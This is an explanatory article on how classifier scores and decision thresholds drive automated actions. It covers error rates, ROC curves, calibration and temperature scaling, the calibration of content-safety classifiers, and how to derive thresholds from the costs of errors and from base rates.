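# How model scores trigger actions in automated systems, and how the choice of threshold affects safety

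## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Many automated systems act on the output of a classifier, a model trained to sort inputs into two classes, such as a pedestrian in the road or an empty lane, a harmful message or a harmless one, or a deteriorating patient or a stable one. In most of these systems, the model gives each input a score, a number that is higher when there is stronger evidence of the event the system is meant to detect. A separate rule compares the score with a set value, the threshold. When the score reaches the threshold, another part of the system, the action module, brakes, blocks, alerts or escalates. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) define the decision for an input x with score s(x) and threshold τ as 1 if s(x) ≥ τ and 0 if s(x) < τ.

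The threshold is a single number that an engineer can change in seconds. For a given model and stream of cases, it determines how many real events the system misses and how many harmless cases trigger it.

### From input to action

Suppose a user types a message into a chat application, which sends the text to OpenAI's moderation model. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), that model accepts text or images and returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. The flags and scores do not block anything by themselves. When a developer requests moderation scores together with a generated reply, the language model "still generates normally", according to OpenAI's guide, and the developer has to review the results before showing the reply or taking any further step.

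The system needs a rule to stop the message. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a documentation page for software that puts safeguards around language models, gives a short example. The rule makes the system refuse to respond if the overall flag is positive, then compares individual category scores with thresholds the developer chooses. In this example, it checks whether the violence score exceeds 0.5. If the message scores 0.62 for violence, it triggers the custom rule regardless of the overall flag.

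Physical systems follow the same steps from score to action. *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli, describes an intrusion detector for a car's internal network, which carries messages between the units that control the brakes, engine and steering. A model scores the traffic, a decision function converts the score into "positive" or "negative", and a positive result triggers a reaction such as switching off connectivity or blocking a network address. If the detector misses an attack, the attacker keeps control of the vehicle. The cause may be a model that gave the attack a low score, or a threshold set above even a fairly high score. A correct detection can also fail to stop the attack because the reaction was too slow or was the wrong one.

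### Why the model gives a score and not an action

scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide to a widely used machine-learning library, separates the statistical problem from the decision problem with an everyday example. One can ask what the chance of rain is tomorrow, and one can ask whether to take an umbrella. The forecast is the same for everyone in town, but the answer about the umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

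Developers often cannot know how much harm each kind of error will do. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, give the example of speaker verification, in which a model scores the evidence that two recordings are of the same person. A missed match may do much more harm in a search for a particular speaker than in controlling access to a bank account. In forensic work, a wrong match may be the worse error. Someone training a general-purpose speaker model has no specific application in mind, so Ferrer and colleagues recommend that the model output probabilities and that a later stage make the decision. This approach assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies.

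Conditions also change after training, and an operator can respond by changing the threshold without retraining the model. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives the example of a model trained on equal numbers of positive and negative cases and then deployed where positives outnumber negatives four to one. If the scores are calibrated, the operator can lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. In scikit-learn's insurance example, tuning the threshold to an insurer's measure of business value moves it from the default 0.5 to about 0.02, with no change to the scores. *OpenAI moderation guardrail*, a guide to software built around the moderation model described above, shows how a developer who wants to block borderline text can set the threshold to 0.1.

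One set of scores can also serve several purposes. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests using the overall flag for a first decision and the category scores for logging, routing, audit trails or human review queues. A model that output only "block" could not support all these uses.

### Counting the errors in 1,000 cases

In an invented example, a system scores 1,000 cases, of which 100 are real events and 900 are harmless. The base rate, the share of real events among all cases, is 10%.

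| Score | Real events | Harmless cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.8 or higher | 50 | 9 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 30 | 36 |
| 0.2 to just under 0.5 | 15 | 135 |
| Under 0.2 | 5 | 720 |
| All cases | 100 | 900 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the system acts on 125 cases, 80 of them real events and 45 harmless. Four rates describe this result:

- The detection rate is the share of real events whose score reaches the threshold: 80 of 100, or 80%. Medical writers call it sensitivity, and computer scientists call it recall.
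- The miss rate is the share of real events that stay below the threshold: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that reach the threshold: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of triggered actions that a real event triggered: 80 of 125, or 64%.

In this example, the false positive rate is 5%, but 36% of the alarms are false. The first figure is a share of all negative cases and the second is a share of all alarms. Much confusion about alarm systems comes from mixing up these denominators.

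Now the operator moves the threshold, first up to 0.8 and then down to 0.2.

| Threshold | Events detected | Events missed | False alarms | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 9 | 50% | 1% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 95% | 20% | 35% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces misses from 50 to 5 but raises false alarms from 9 to 180. Each extra event caught adds more false alarms as the threshold falls. Going from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 30 more events and adds 36 false alarms, a little over one per extra event. Going from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 15 more and adds 135 false alarms, or nine per extra event.

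Whether nine false alarms for one detection is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In scikit-learn's example, doctors looking for tumours accept more false positives because a missed cancer does far more harm than further tests. Gharib and colleagues generalise this to safety-critical systems, treating misses as the direct trigger of catastrophes and assuming that false alarms mostly reduce availability and usability. That assumption is reasonable for an intrusion detector but poorly suited to an automatic braking system, where a false alarm could cause a crash by making a car brake hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind.

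Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly, doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. In the example it is 94.1% at a threshold of 0.8, 93.5% at 0.5 and 81.5% at 0.2, so anyone who maximises accuracy would choose 0.8, which misses half of the real events. A system that never acts would be 90% accurate. As Flores and colleagues point out, accuracy implicitly gives both kinds of error equal weight. They used a language model to survey the measures in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, with a share above half.

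*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that even the detection rate and the false positive rate are irrelevant to the choice of treatment. Both are calculated from patients whose true condition is known, but the doctor knows only the test result and needs the probability of disease given that result. This is right for a single patient, and it is the reason for reporting precision, the share of alarms that are correct. But precision falls as real events become rarer, even if the model and the threshold stay the same. Whoever sets a threshold for a whole stream of cases still needs the two rates, combined with the base rate and the consequences of each kind of error.

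### What a yes or no leaves out

Separating the score from the action discards useful information. In the example, with the threshold at 0.5, 36 of the 45 false alarms have scores below 0.8 and 15 of the 20 misses have scores of at least 0.2, so most of the errors fall in the two middle bands. An action module that receives only "yes" or "no" responds to a score of 0.51 exactly as it responds to 0.99.

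Gharib and colleagues illustrate the loss with two hypothetical classifiers tested on the same 76 cases. Each gets 69 cases right, raises 4 false alarms and misses 3 events, so every measure computed from these counts is the same for both. One classifier's errors are spread over scores from 4 to 9, while the other's occur only at 6 and 7. An engineer could treat the second classifier's predictions at those two scores as unreliable and use the rest with more confidence, but only with access to the scores.

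The same researchers observed in earlier work that many errors cluster around the threshold, but this is not guaranteed. Passing the score along with the decision helps with doubtful cases, but not with real events to which the model gives a confidently low score. Five real events in the invented example score below 0.2, and a module that received their scores would be even less likely to act on them.

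### The ROC curve

Each threshold yields one pair of detection rate and false positive rate, called its operating point. The three operating points in the example so far are 50% detection at 1% false positives, 80% at 5%, and 95% at 20%. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) describes how continuously lowering the threshold from the top of the score range to the bottom traces out a curve, from a system that never acts to one that always does. This curve is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The usual plot has the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis, so a perfect system would sit in the top left corner.

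The curve helps to distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the threshold, because changing the threshold only moves the system along the curve. If the curve has an acceptable point but the system is running at an unacceptable one, the threshold is wrong. If no point is acceptable, the system needs a better model or better sensors.

The name and much of the theory come from radar. At the University of Michigan in the 1950s, Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of ideal signal detectors. Spike Tanner, John Swets and David Green applied it to the study of human hearing and perception, according to Acoustics Today (2021). The resulting signal detection theory treats an observer's ability to tell signal from noise separately from the level of evidence at which the observer answers "yes". Swets later helped bring the theory into medical diagnosis, according to the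 Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*.

*Distant Early Warning Line Radars* (Naka and Ward, 2000) describes an alarm, developed in 1953 for Arctic radar stations, that applied a threshold in hardware. The radar's output moved a needle on a meter. When it touched an adjustable second needle, which set the threshold, an electrical contact closed and a bell rang. The designers aimed for one false alarm a day, out of 1,728,000 decisions. Crews later turned off the alarms on the search radars. Naka and Ward think the most likely reason was trouble tuning an oscillator, which would have affected the signal before it reached the threshold.

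*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that an ROC curve does not determine which threshold to use. A common shortcut is to choose the point nearest the top left corner. In the invented example, the thresholds 0.5 and 0.2 are equally far from that corner, but 0.5 gives 20 misses and 45 false alarms, while 0.2 gives 5 misses and 180 false alarms. Distance from the corner therefore cannot determine which threshold a hospital or a carmaker should prefer.

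### Why the area under the curve is not enough

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real event receives a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. It measures how well a model ranks cases, and Flores and colleagues consider it appropriate when a fixed but still unknown number of cases will get a scarce resource, such as intensive care beds.

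However, a deployed system runs at one threshold, while the AUC averages over all of them. If we join the three points of the invented example and the two ends of the curve with straight lines, the area under them is about 0.94. Of this, 0.78 comes from false positive rates above 20%, where few operators would run the system, and less than 0.03 comes from rates up to 5%.

In *Beyond ROC-AUC*, Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026) measured how misleading AUC can be by testing seven pretrained systems that verify identity from a face, voice, iris or fingerprint. Such systems often run at strict settings that allow about one false match in 100 or 1,000 comparisons of different people, or even fewer. The voice system x-vector had a seemingly excellent AUC of 0.975, but at one false match in 1,000 it recognised only 45.3% of true matches. Another voice system, ECAPA-TDNN, recognised 94.9% at the same setting,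 although its AUC was only 0.024 higher.

The choice of measure even reversed the ranking of two face systems. FaceNet had the higher AUC (0.985 against 0.979 for ArcFace), but ArcFace detected more true matches at one false match in 1,000 (92.2% against 91.4%). Both differences were statistically significant, but the test resampled pairs of images as if they were independent, though the same people appear in many pairs. Ahmed and Imtiaz acknowledge that this can understate the uncertainty. The reversal needs a stricter test because the gap is under one percentage point, compared with almost 50 points in the voice result.

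Curves that cross also matter to anyone who expects requirements to change. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* shows three classifiers, each best under a different limit on the false positive rate, and concludes that a system built around a single "best" classifier is brittle if the limit can change. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-1 has for some time offered a remedy for biometric systems by calling for error rates to be reported at stated operating points, with an uncertainty interval on every value. But Ahmed and Imtiaz find that many publications still lead with a single summary number.

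## How training produces a score, and what the number means

The ROC curve depends only on how a model ranks its cases, so halving every score would leave the curve unchanged. A rule with a fixed threshold of 0.8 depends on the scores' actual values, and it would never act if they were halved, because none could exceed 0.5. Choosing a threshold therefore requires knowing how the scores are produced and whether a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance.

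### From the last layer to a number between 0 and 1

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In a two-class classifier, the last layer multiplies every number it receives by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The result is one raw value z, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function maps it to a value between 0 and 1:

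p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88 and a logit of 4 becomes 0.98. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability.

A classifier with several classes produces one logit for each class. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. With two classes, this is the same as applying the sigmoid to the difference between the two logits. The outputs add up to 1 even in a network with random weights, so any match between them and real frequencies has to come from training.

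### Why log loss aims at the true probability

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Classifiers usually use log loss. For a case with score p, the loss is −ln p if the event is real and −ln(1 − p) if the case is harmless. A real event with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30.

Take a group of inputs that the model cannot tell apart, and suppose that a share q of them are real events. The model has to give them all the same score p, so the average loss in the group is

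L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its slope is

dL/dp = (p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the loss is lowest at p = q. If 30% of the group are real events, a score of 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.611, compared with 0.693 for a score of 0.5 and 0.765 for a score of 0.1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard general result that, in expectation, only the true conditional probabilities minimise log loss.

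For a single case, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit is p − y, where y is 1 for a real event and 0 for a harmless case. During training, each real event therefore raises the logit by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and each harmless case lowers it by an amount proportional to p. In the group with 30% real events, these changes cancel out at p = 0.3, so training moves the score toward that value.

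### What pulls the score away from the probability

The derivation assumes unlimited data, correct labels and the same mix of cases in training and in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a suitable training objective does not by itself guarantee calibrated results.

The first difficulty is limited data. In a training set of photographs or messages, almost every input occurs once, with a label of 1 or 0. A large network can tell all of these inputs apart, so each "group" has one member and q is either 0 or 1. Once the network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by making its logits more extreme. Guo and colleagues saw this when training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the share of wrong answers on new images fell from 29% to 27%, but the log loss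 on those images rose because the network's probability estimates were getting worse.

This kind of overfitting is hard to see in the training data, because a network that is nearly always right about its training cases, and nearly certain about them, is well calibrated there. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) reports that both small and very large models are calibrated on their training data, and treats the difference in calibration between training data and new data as a separate quantity to measure. Engineers therefore need to check calibration on labelled cases that they kept out of training.

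Label errors change the scores a model learns to produce. If annotators flip 5% of labels at random, a group of only real events will have 95% positive labels, and a group with no real events will have 5%. A model that matches these rates exactly will never score an obviously harmless case below 0.05. Labels can also hide disagreement between annotators. If six of ten people judge a message harmful, a majority vote records only "harmful". *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the common calibration methods all assume one correct label per case, and proposes fitting scores to the spread of annotators' answers instead.

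Engineers also change the class mix on purpose, often training on equal numbers of real events and harmless cases when real events are rare. If the true base rate is 1%, the odds of a real event are 1 to 99 in use but 1 to 1 in training. A score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, in training then corresponds to odds of 9 to 99 in use, a probability of about 8%. Adding ln(1/99), about −4.6, to every logit corrects this, provided that the cases within each class look the same in use as in training.

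### Four kinds of score

The output of a sigmoid or softmax trained with log loss on labelled cases is a class probability. Of all the types of score, it can most reasonably be read as the actual chance that a case belongs to the class, subject to the problems above.

An object detector, such as one that looks for pedestrians in a camera image, proposes many boxes and gives each a confidence. Testers usually count a box as correct only if it has the right class and overlaps a hand-drawn box by at least a set amount. Whether 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct therefore depends on the overlap rule, and a stricter rule lowers the share of correct boxes without changing any confidence. Even a well-calibrated detector gives no probability for a pedestrian if it proposed no box around them.

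Face recognition software instead uses a network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, then compares two lists, often by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. Training makes the lists for photographs of the same person more similar, but a similarity of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of a match. That chance also depends on who is being compared. Most people who try to unlock a phone own it, while nearly all the faces in a large database belong to someone other than the person sought. Converting similarities to probabilities requires fitting a conversion to pairs of photographs from the intended use, each labelled as showing the same person or different people.

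The same problem affects comparisons between images and text. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that raw similarities from models such as CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image, give nearly uniform probabilities without rescaling. If two captions have similarities of 0.30 and 0.20, softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. Dividing both similarities by 0.01 first raises the better caption's probability above 0.999, so the apparent certainty comes almost entirely from the divisor.

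A language model can also act as a classifier. The system asks it whether some content is safe or unsafe and reads the probability that the reply starts with each word. It usually rescales these two probabilities so that they add up to 1. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.03 and "safe" 0.01, the score is 0.75, even though other words have a combined probability of 0.96. For a general-purpose model, the score measures how likely a word is to follow this particular prompt. For a dedicated safeguard model, trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples, it is closer to the probability that the content is unsafe. In both cases, an operator should treat the score as that probability only after checking it on labelled cases with the exact prompt in use.

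*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that confidence scores from different models become comparable after calibration. Without calibration, a threshold of 0.7 can mean something different for each model.

### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, an engineer sorts labelled cases into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share of real events. Suppose the 1,000 cases of the invented example, 100 of them real events, have the following average scores:

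| Score | Cases | Average score | Real events | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 or higher | 59 | 0.90 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 66 | 0.65 | 30 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 to just under 0.5 | 150 | 0.30 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Under 0.2 | 725 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

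ECE = (59 × 0.053 + 66 × 0.195 + 150 × 0.200 + 725 × 0.043) / 1,000 = 0.077

The scores are all higher than the observed frequencies, by about 8 percentage points on average. Added together, they predict 177 real events, but there were 100.

The lowest band contributes 0.031 of the 0.077 total because it holds most of the cases. A system with its threshold at 0.5 depends much more on the two middle bands, where the gap is 0.20. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any band, which is 0.20 here.

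When ECE is calculated, scores that are too high and too low can also cancel out within a band. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work showing that ECE tends to understate miscalibration as a result. ECE can also be low for a useless model. One that gave all 1,000 cases a score of 0.10 would have an ECE of zero but could not tell events from harmless cases.

Researchers also use the name for two different measurements. Some compare the event's score with the event's frequency, as in the table. Others compare the model's confidence in the class it chose with how often that choice was right. The scores around 0.30 look too high by the first measurement. They look underconfident by the second, because the model is 70% confident that those cases are harmless and is right 90% of the time. The first measurement is more useful for setting a threshold on the event's score.

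### Temperature scaling

The simplest widely used correction divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying the sigmoid:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Temperature scaling divides the network's logits by a single number, the temperature T, before the softmax, or before the sigmoid when there are only two classes. The engineer leaves the network's weights unchanged and chooses the T that minimises log loss on held-out labelled cases. With two classes, a T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1.

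Dividing by a positive number never changes which of two logits is larger, so a two-class model ranks its cases exactly as before. Its ROC curve and AUC stay the same. The scores move, however, and a fixed threshold does not move with them. Here are four cases at T = 2:

| Case | Score before | Score after |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.40 |

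With a threshold of 0.8, A and B triggered the action before, but only A does afterwards. With a threshold of 0.35, three cases triggered it before, and all four do afterwards. The result is certain to stay the same only at 0.5, because a logit of zero remains zero. An operator who wants to keep the same actions also has to convert the threshold, in this case from 0.8 to 0.67.

Temperature scaling cannot correct every kind of error. In the invented example, all four bands score too high, and a temperature above 1 would raise the scores in the 0.30 band further. Platt scaling replaces z/T with az + b, and the constant b can shift all the scores down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that temperature scaling is the special case in which b is 0. If every case has its band's average score, a = 1.3 and b = −1.1 reduce the ECE from 0.077 to about 0.002. The lower figure understates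 the error to expect on new cases, because it comes from the same cases used to choose a and b.

More flexible corrections can also overfit. Guo and colleagues tested matrix scaling, which has about 10,000 parameters on a 100-class task, and fitted it on 5,000 images. On a 110-layer network, it raised the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, while temperature scaling, which has one parameter, lowered the ECE to 1.3%.

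In *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how many actions recalibrating scores can change. They used CLIP to score whether images generated by Stable Diffusion models showed a given concept, such as a copyrighted style or unsafe content, and treated the raw cosine similarity as a probability. They fitted corrections on 2,688 human-labelled images and tested them on six held-out groups of 192 images. For each threshold from 0.05 to 0.95, they counted the images for which the raw and corrected scores led to different actions.

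The largest change was in a group of images made with disguised prompts and learned embeddings (numerical stand-ins for words). At a threshold of 0.60, correcting the scores changed the action for 16.9% of these images. The correction used isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the scores, and it cut the ECE from 0.176 to 0.081. Averaged over all thresholds, correcting the scores changed between 5.2% and 9.6% of actions, depending on the group. The 16.9% does not match a whole number of images out of 192 (32 would be 16.7% and 33 would be 17.2%), so its last digit deserves little weight.

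A changed action is also not necessarily better. Xu and colleagues had no independent record of the right action for each image, and they present the figure as a measure of sensitivity to recalibration, not accuracy. The figure is still a good reason to test recalibration separately, as a change to the running system, even when the model's weights stay the same.

### Are neural networks overconfident?

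In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that this no longer held for the deeper networks of the time. On most of their image and text datasets, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 4% and 10%, and the networks were more confident than they were accurate. The error was larger in networks that were deeper, wider, or trained with weaker limits on the size of the weights.

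Later measurements don't support that finding as a general fact about neural networks, though many writers still repeat it as one. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers at the time were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions (small filters applied across the image). *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found underconfidence in later models. On ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, the ConvNeXt model was right 86.2% of the time but underconfident, with an ECE of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively.

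The two networks tested on brain tumour scans in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) were also mildly underconfident. Temperature scaling, with a fitted temperature that averaged 0.62, reduced the ECE from about 0.07 to 0.02 or less.

Temperature scaling can make calibration worse when the data differ from those used to fit the temperature. Hekler and colleagues also tested their models on increasingly corrupted photographs, using a temperature fitted on clean ones. At the two most severe levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised the ECE of a model called EVA by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction. Corruption generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, which brings an underconfident model closer to good calibration. If temperature scaling has already raised the model's confidence, corruption then makes it overconfident.

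### Scores from safety classifiers

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. All six were overconfident, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.126 to 0.368. Fitting one temperature per model cut the error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

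The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which is a drastic correction. At a temperature of 9, a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.62, and a corrected score reaches 0.9 only when the raw odds are at least about 387 million to 1. An operator who applied this correction and kept a threshold of 0.9 would have a filter that caught almost nothing. These temperatures also apply to a test set that is half harmful, unlike most real streams of messages.

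A well-calibrated model can still moderate content poorly. Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.127, but missed 54% of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of benign items. Temperature scaling fixes neither problem because it doesn't change decisions at a threshold of 0.5. Four dedicated safeguard models had better calibration and fewer false alarms than the general-purpose average, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items, respectively.

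*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested how the threshold affects three models' F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. The dataset has 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, all of which native speakers wrote or checked. The scores came from the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe". For ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 was highest near a threshold of 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose towards the usual 0.5 and beyond. The threshold made little difference for Gemma-3-it 27B, a general-purpose model that tended to flag too much.

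The threshold that maximises F1 is below 0.5 even for perfectly calibrated scores, so a low best threshold does not by itself prove miscalibration. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of all flags and all real events. Flagging one more case with probability p adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. The best threshold for calibrated scores is therefore half the best F1. In two of the benchmark's three parts, about half the cases are harmful, so flagging everything gives an F1 of about 0.67, and the best threshold for calibrated scores could not be below about 0.33. A best threshold near 0.1 strongly suggests that both safeguard models give harmful text scores that are too low.

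Tasawong and colleagues also looked at "sensitive" items, on which annotators had not reached a clear majority. A calibrated model would often score these items in the middle of the range. All three models tended to score them as clearly safe or clearly harmful, so moving the threshold a little would change few decisions about them.

The wording of the prompt can move a score as much as the content does. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested seven models that take both images and text on two benchmarks, with 2,037 and 4,031 test items. They asked the same safety question in 15 wordings, with the same two possible labels. For each of the 14 pairs of model and benchmark, the standard deviation of an input's score across wordings averaged between 0.16 and 0.30. An input with an average score of 0.5 could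 easily get 0.3 with one wording and 0.7 with another. In every pair, the model made more errors on the 10% of inputs whose scores varied most than on the 10% whose scores varied least.

The scores were also poor probabilities. For each pair, Weng and colleagues examined the wording with the median log loss. With that wording, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points, and in all 14 pairs the log loss was worse than if every input had been given a score of 0.5.

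Averaging the scores from all 15 wordings, which requires no labelled data, gave a lower log loss than the best single wording in 13 of the 14 pairs. Averaging three wordings gave 60% of the improvement and took three times as much computation as using one. Choosing and calibrating a single wording with labelled data from the first benchmark worked better still on new items from that benchmark, with an average log loss of 0.546, compared with 0.566 for a calibrated average and 0.624 for an uncalibrated one. On the second benchmark, without refitting, the calibrated average did better than the calibrated single wording for six of the seven models. A team can therefore use a single calibrated wording if its labelled examples match its own traffic, but it has a reason to run the extra queries if it expects different traffic.

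## Deriving a threshold from the costs of the two errors

Suppose a calibrated model gives a case a probability p of being a real event. If the system acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Acting costs less when (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

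The right-hand side is the threshold. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false positive, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01. Among 100 cases that each have a probability of 0.01, one is real on average. Acting on all of them produces 99 false positives at 1 unit each, and ignoring them produces one miss at 99 units, so the two choices cost the same. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be measured in any shared unit. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money.

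*On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that the same rule is the best available to someone who sees only the score, provided the score is calibrated. In the invented example of 1,000 cases, scores in the lowest band averaged 0.05, but only 5 of its 725 cases (0.7%) were real events. If a miss costs 99 units and a false alarm costs 1, ignoring the whole band costs 495 units and acting on it costs 720. An operator who applied the threshold of 0.01 to the raw scores could still act on much of the band.

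### When the action does harm of its own

The formula above assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, but hard braking has a cost even when there is a pedestrian ahead. To account for such costs, C_FP should be the extra cost of acting on a harmless case compared with leaving it alone, and C_FN the extra cost of ignoring a real event compared with acting on it.

In an invented example, a car collision costs 100 units, hard braking costs 1 unit whether or not the obstacle is real, and braking always prevents the collision. Needless braking costs 1 unit more than driving on, and ignoring a real obstacle costs 99 units more than braking for it, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. If a lorry is close behind and hard braking has a 10% chance of causing a rear-end crash that costs 40 units, braking costs 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 5 units, and the threshold rises to 5 / (5 + 95) = 0.05. With a 50%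 chance of a rear-end crash, braking costs 21 units and the threshold is 0.21. The right threshold can therefore change from one second to the next as the gap behind the car changes.

The threshold also depends on how well the action works. If braking prevents only half of the collisions, the threshold with a 10% crash risk doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give a medical example. A drug cuts the relative risk of a heart attack by 10% and gives 1% of patients a side effect that is just as harmful. The drug is worth taking only if a patient's risk of a heart attack is at least 10%, because at 10% it lowers that risk by one percentage point, which equals the risk of the side effect. If the drug cut the relative risk by 20%, the threshold would be 5%. If the action does more harm than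 the event it prevents, the system should not act at any score.

Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card fraud, refusing a payment of x dollars gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate, because the customer is annoyed. Approving the payment loses x dollars if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of x if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 40%, but a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%.

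### The likelihood ratio and a changed base rate

The same rule has a second form that keeps the evidence in the score apart from the base rate. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more often that score occurs among real events than among harmless cases. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds given by the base rate π by this ratio to get the odds that the case is real. The system should therefore act when

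likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π.

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false positive, the required likelihood ratio is 0.09 at a base rate of 10%, 1 at a base rate of 1%, and 10.1 at a base rate of 0.1%. Rarer events require stronger evidence even when the costs stay the same. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that costs and base rates enter the problem only through their combined ratio. Halving the odds of an event therefore has the same effect on the required ratio as halving the cost of a miss. The likelihood ratio is the slope of the ROC curve, so the best operating point is where the slope equals the required ratio. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) uses the same conversion for a system with two thresholds that makes no decision between them.

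The earlier correction for training on equal numbers of real events and harmless cases is a special case of a rule that Elkan derives for any change in the base rate:

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the old base rate and π′ the new one. Suppose a model calibrated at a base rate of 10% moves to a site where the base rate is 1%. The base-rate odds fall from 1/9 to 1/99, so all odds shrink by a factor of 11.

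The operator can get the same decisions by correcting every score and keeping the threshold at 0.01, or by leaving the scores alone and raising the threshold to 0.10 (odds of 11/99). An operator who does neither will act on cases with a true probability as low as 0.09%. Among cases at that probability, there are about 1,089 false positives for each event detected, while the costs of the two errors justify only 99.

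The correction works only if each class looks the same at both sites, so it cannot fix scores that a worse camera has changed.

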